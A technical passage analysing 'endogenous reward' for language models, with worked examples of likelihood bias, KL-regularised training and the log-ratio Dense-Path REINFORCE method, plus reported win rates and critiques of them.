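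The choice of constants affects the reward of every token. Suppose a model writes X first with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2, and then writes one of two final tokens with equal probability. If the logits are simply the log-probabilities, all the soft values are zero. Adding 5 to both logits that follow Y changes the rewards of a response that starts with Y as follows:

| Logits | Reward for Y | Reward for the final token | Total |
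|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −1.609 | −0.693 | −2.303 |
| With 5 added after Y | −6.609 | 4.307 | −2.303 |

These two models have the same next-token training loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the logits after a prefix sums to zero over the vocabulary, so training never directly changes the logits' average. That average depends on the network's design, its initial weights and the side effects of other updates. We therefore can't take a single token's endogenous reward as evidence of how useful the token is.

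The total is better determined. The intermediate soft values cancel, and V is zero after the last token, so the rewards of a response add up to

log π(y|x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt x, so the endogenous reward ranks those responses by their likelihood. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not determine the true reward, and they analyze comparisons between responses instead.

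A likely response is a good response only if the training text comes from near-optimal experts, an assumption that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* states explicitly. Much of the text used to train language models does not come from such experts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to describe the misconception but should not assert it half the time. If the model has learned to assign equal probability to the misconception and the truth, its endogenous reward for each is the same.

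Likelihood also favors short responses. Apart from V(x), a one-word answer with probability 0.3 has a total of −1.2, while a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a total of −71.

Li, Xu and colleagues report that the endogenous reward outperformed existing methods that ask a language model to judge responses, and could also outperform reward models trained on human preferences. Their framework includes adding the question "Is the answer correct?" after a response and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. This measures the model's judgment of the response rather than the response's likelihood, so a model can give a high score to an answer it would rarely write. Good results with this method would therefore not show that likely responses are good.

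### What maximizing the likelihood can add

Li, Xu and colleagues also propose training a language model on its own endogenous reward. As with an expert's log-probabilities, training on this reward leaves the model unchanged if there is an entropy bonus at the same temperature. Without a bonus or penalty, the best policy always writes the most likely response.

With a KL penalty of weight λ toward the original model, the best policy is proportional to

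π(y|x)^(1 + 1/λ),

which makes likely responses still more likely. If the model gives one of two responses 60% of the time, training raises this to 69% at λ = 1 and to 88% at λ = 0.25. This helps if the more likely response is the better one and hurts if it is the worse one. The ranking of the responses never changes.

Training on the total can still improve on choosing the most likely token at each step, because it takes later tokens into account. Suppose a model starts with X 60% of the time and then writes one of 100 equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with Y and has only one continuation. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to X, but the most likely complete response starts with Y.

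Whether this is an improvement depends on the problem. If the 100 continuations are different ways of writing the same correct answer, the model is right 60% of the time before training on its own likelihood with λ = 1, but would be right only 2% of the time afterwards, because the probability of the correct answer is spread over many wordings.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that training on the endogenous reward improves a bound on how far the model falls short of the expert, from one proportional to H² to one proportional to H, where H is the response length. For responses of 1,000 tokens, this makes a large difference in the worst case, because imitation can compound early mistakes. But a lower upper bound does not guarantee a better policy, and this bound is relative to an expert who is soft-optimal for the true reward. The result gives no reason to expect the model to learn what its training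 data do not contain.

### Subtracting an earlier version of the model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the same equivalence but change the reward. They fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, save a copy halfway through, and then reward each token with

log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

Dense-Path REINFORCE gives a high reward to tokens that became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model writes new responses to the same prompts, and a policy-gradient update credits each token with the rewards from that token onward.

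This reward can favor a different response than the likelihood does. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of response A from 0.2 at the halfway point to 0.4 at the end, while response B falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 1 toward the final model, training on the likelihood reward would lower A's probability to 0.31, because B is still more likely. Training on the log-ratio reward would raise it to 0.64, continuing the change from fine-tuning. This is the same extrapolation as in on-policy distillation with a teacher and a reference, except that both models come from one training run. The extrapolation helps if the second half of fine-tuning moved the model in a good direction.

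Li, Vu and colleagues tested the method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o compared the responses with those of the fine-tuned model, so 50% means no change. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts:

| Model | Log-ratio to the halfway copy | Log-probability only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 46.4% |
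| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 58.9% | 48.1% |

Across the three sets of prompts, the log-ratio won 55% to 67% of comparisons, while the plain log-probability won 40% to 51%. Maximizing the fine-tuned model's own likelihood therefore did not clearly improve the responses and often made them worse. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to the bias toward short responses.

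Another variant used the endogenous reward with its value terms, log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′), and won 52% to 64% of comparisons. The formula printed for this variant does not include the halfway copy. If the experiment followed that formula, the result is puzzling. When each token gets credit for all later rewards, the value terms only add V(s), which does not affect the average policy gradient, so the variant should have the same average update as the plain log-probability. The difference might come from noise or from how the training program rescales rewards.

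Copies saved about halfway through training worked best. A copy from near the end differs too little from the final model to give a useful signal, and an early one gives larger but noisier rewards. Giving the whole reward at the end of the response usually worked less well than giving it token by token. With Mistral, the end-of-response reward won slightly less than half of the comparisons.

Subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability removes the automatic penalty for each extra token, but the reward still depends on length. On the final model's own text, the average log-ratio per token is KL(π_final‖π_half), which cannot be negative. At the start of reinforcement learning, longer responses therefore tend to have higher total rewards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to prefer longer answers, so length may account for part of the gain in win rate.
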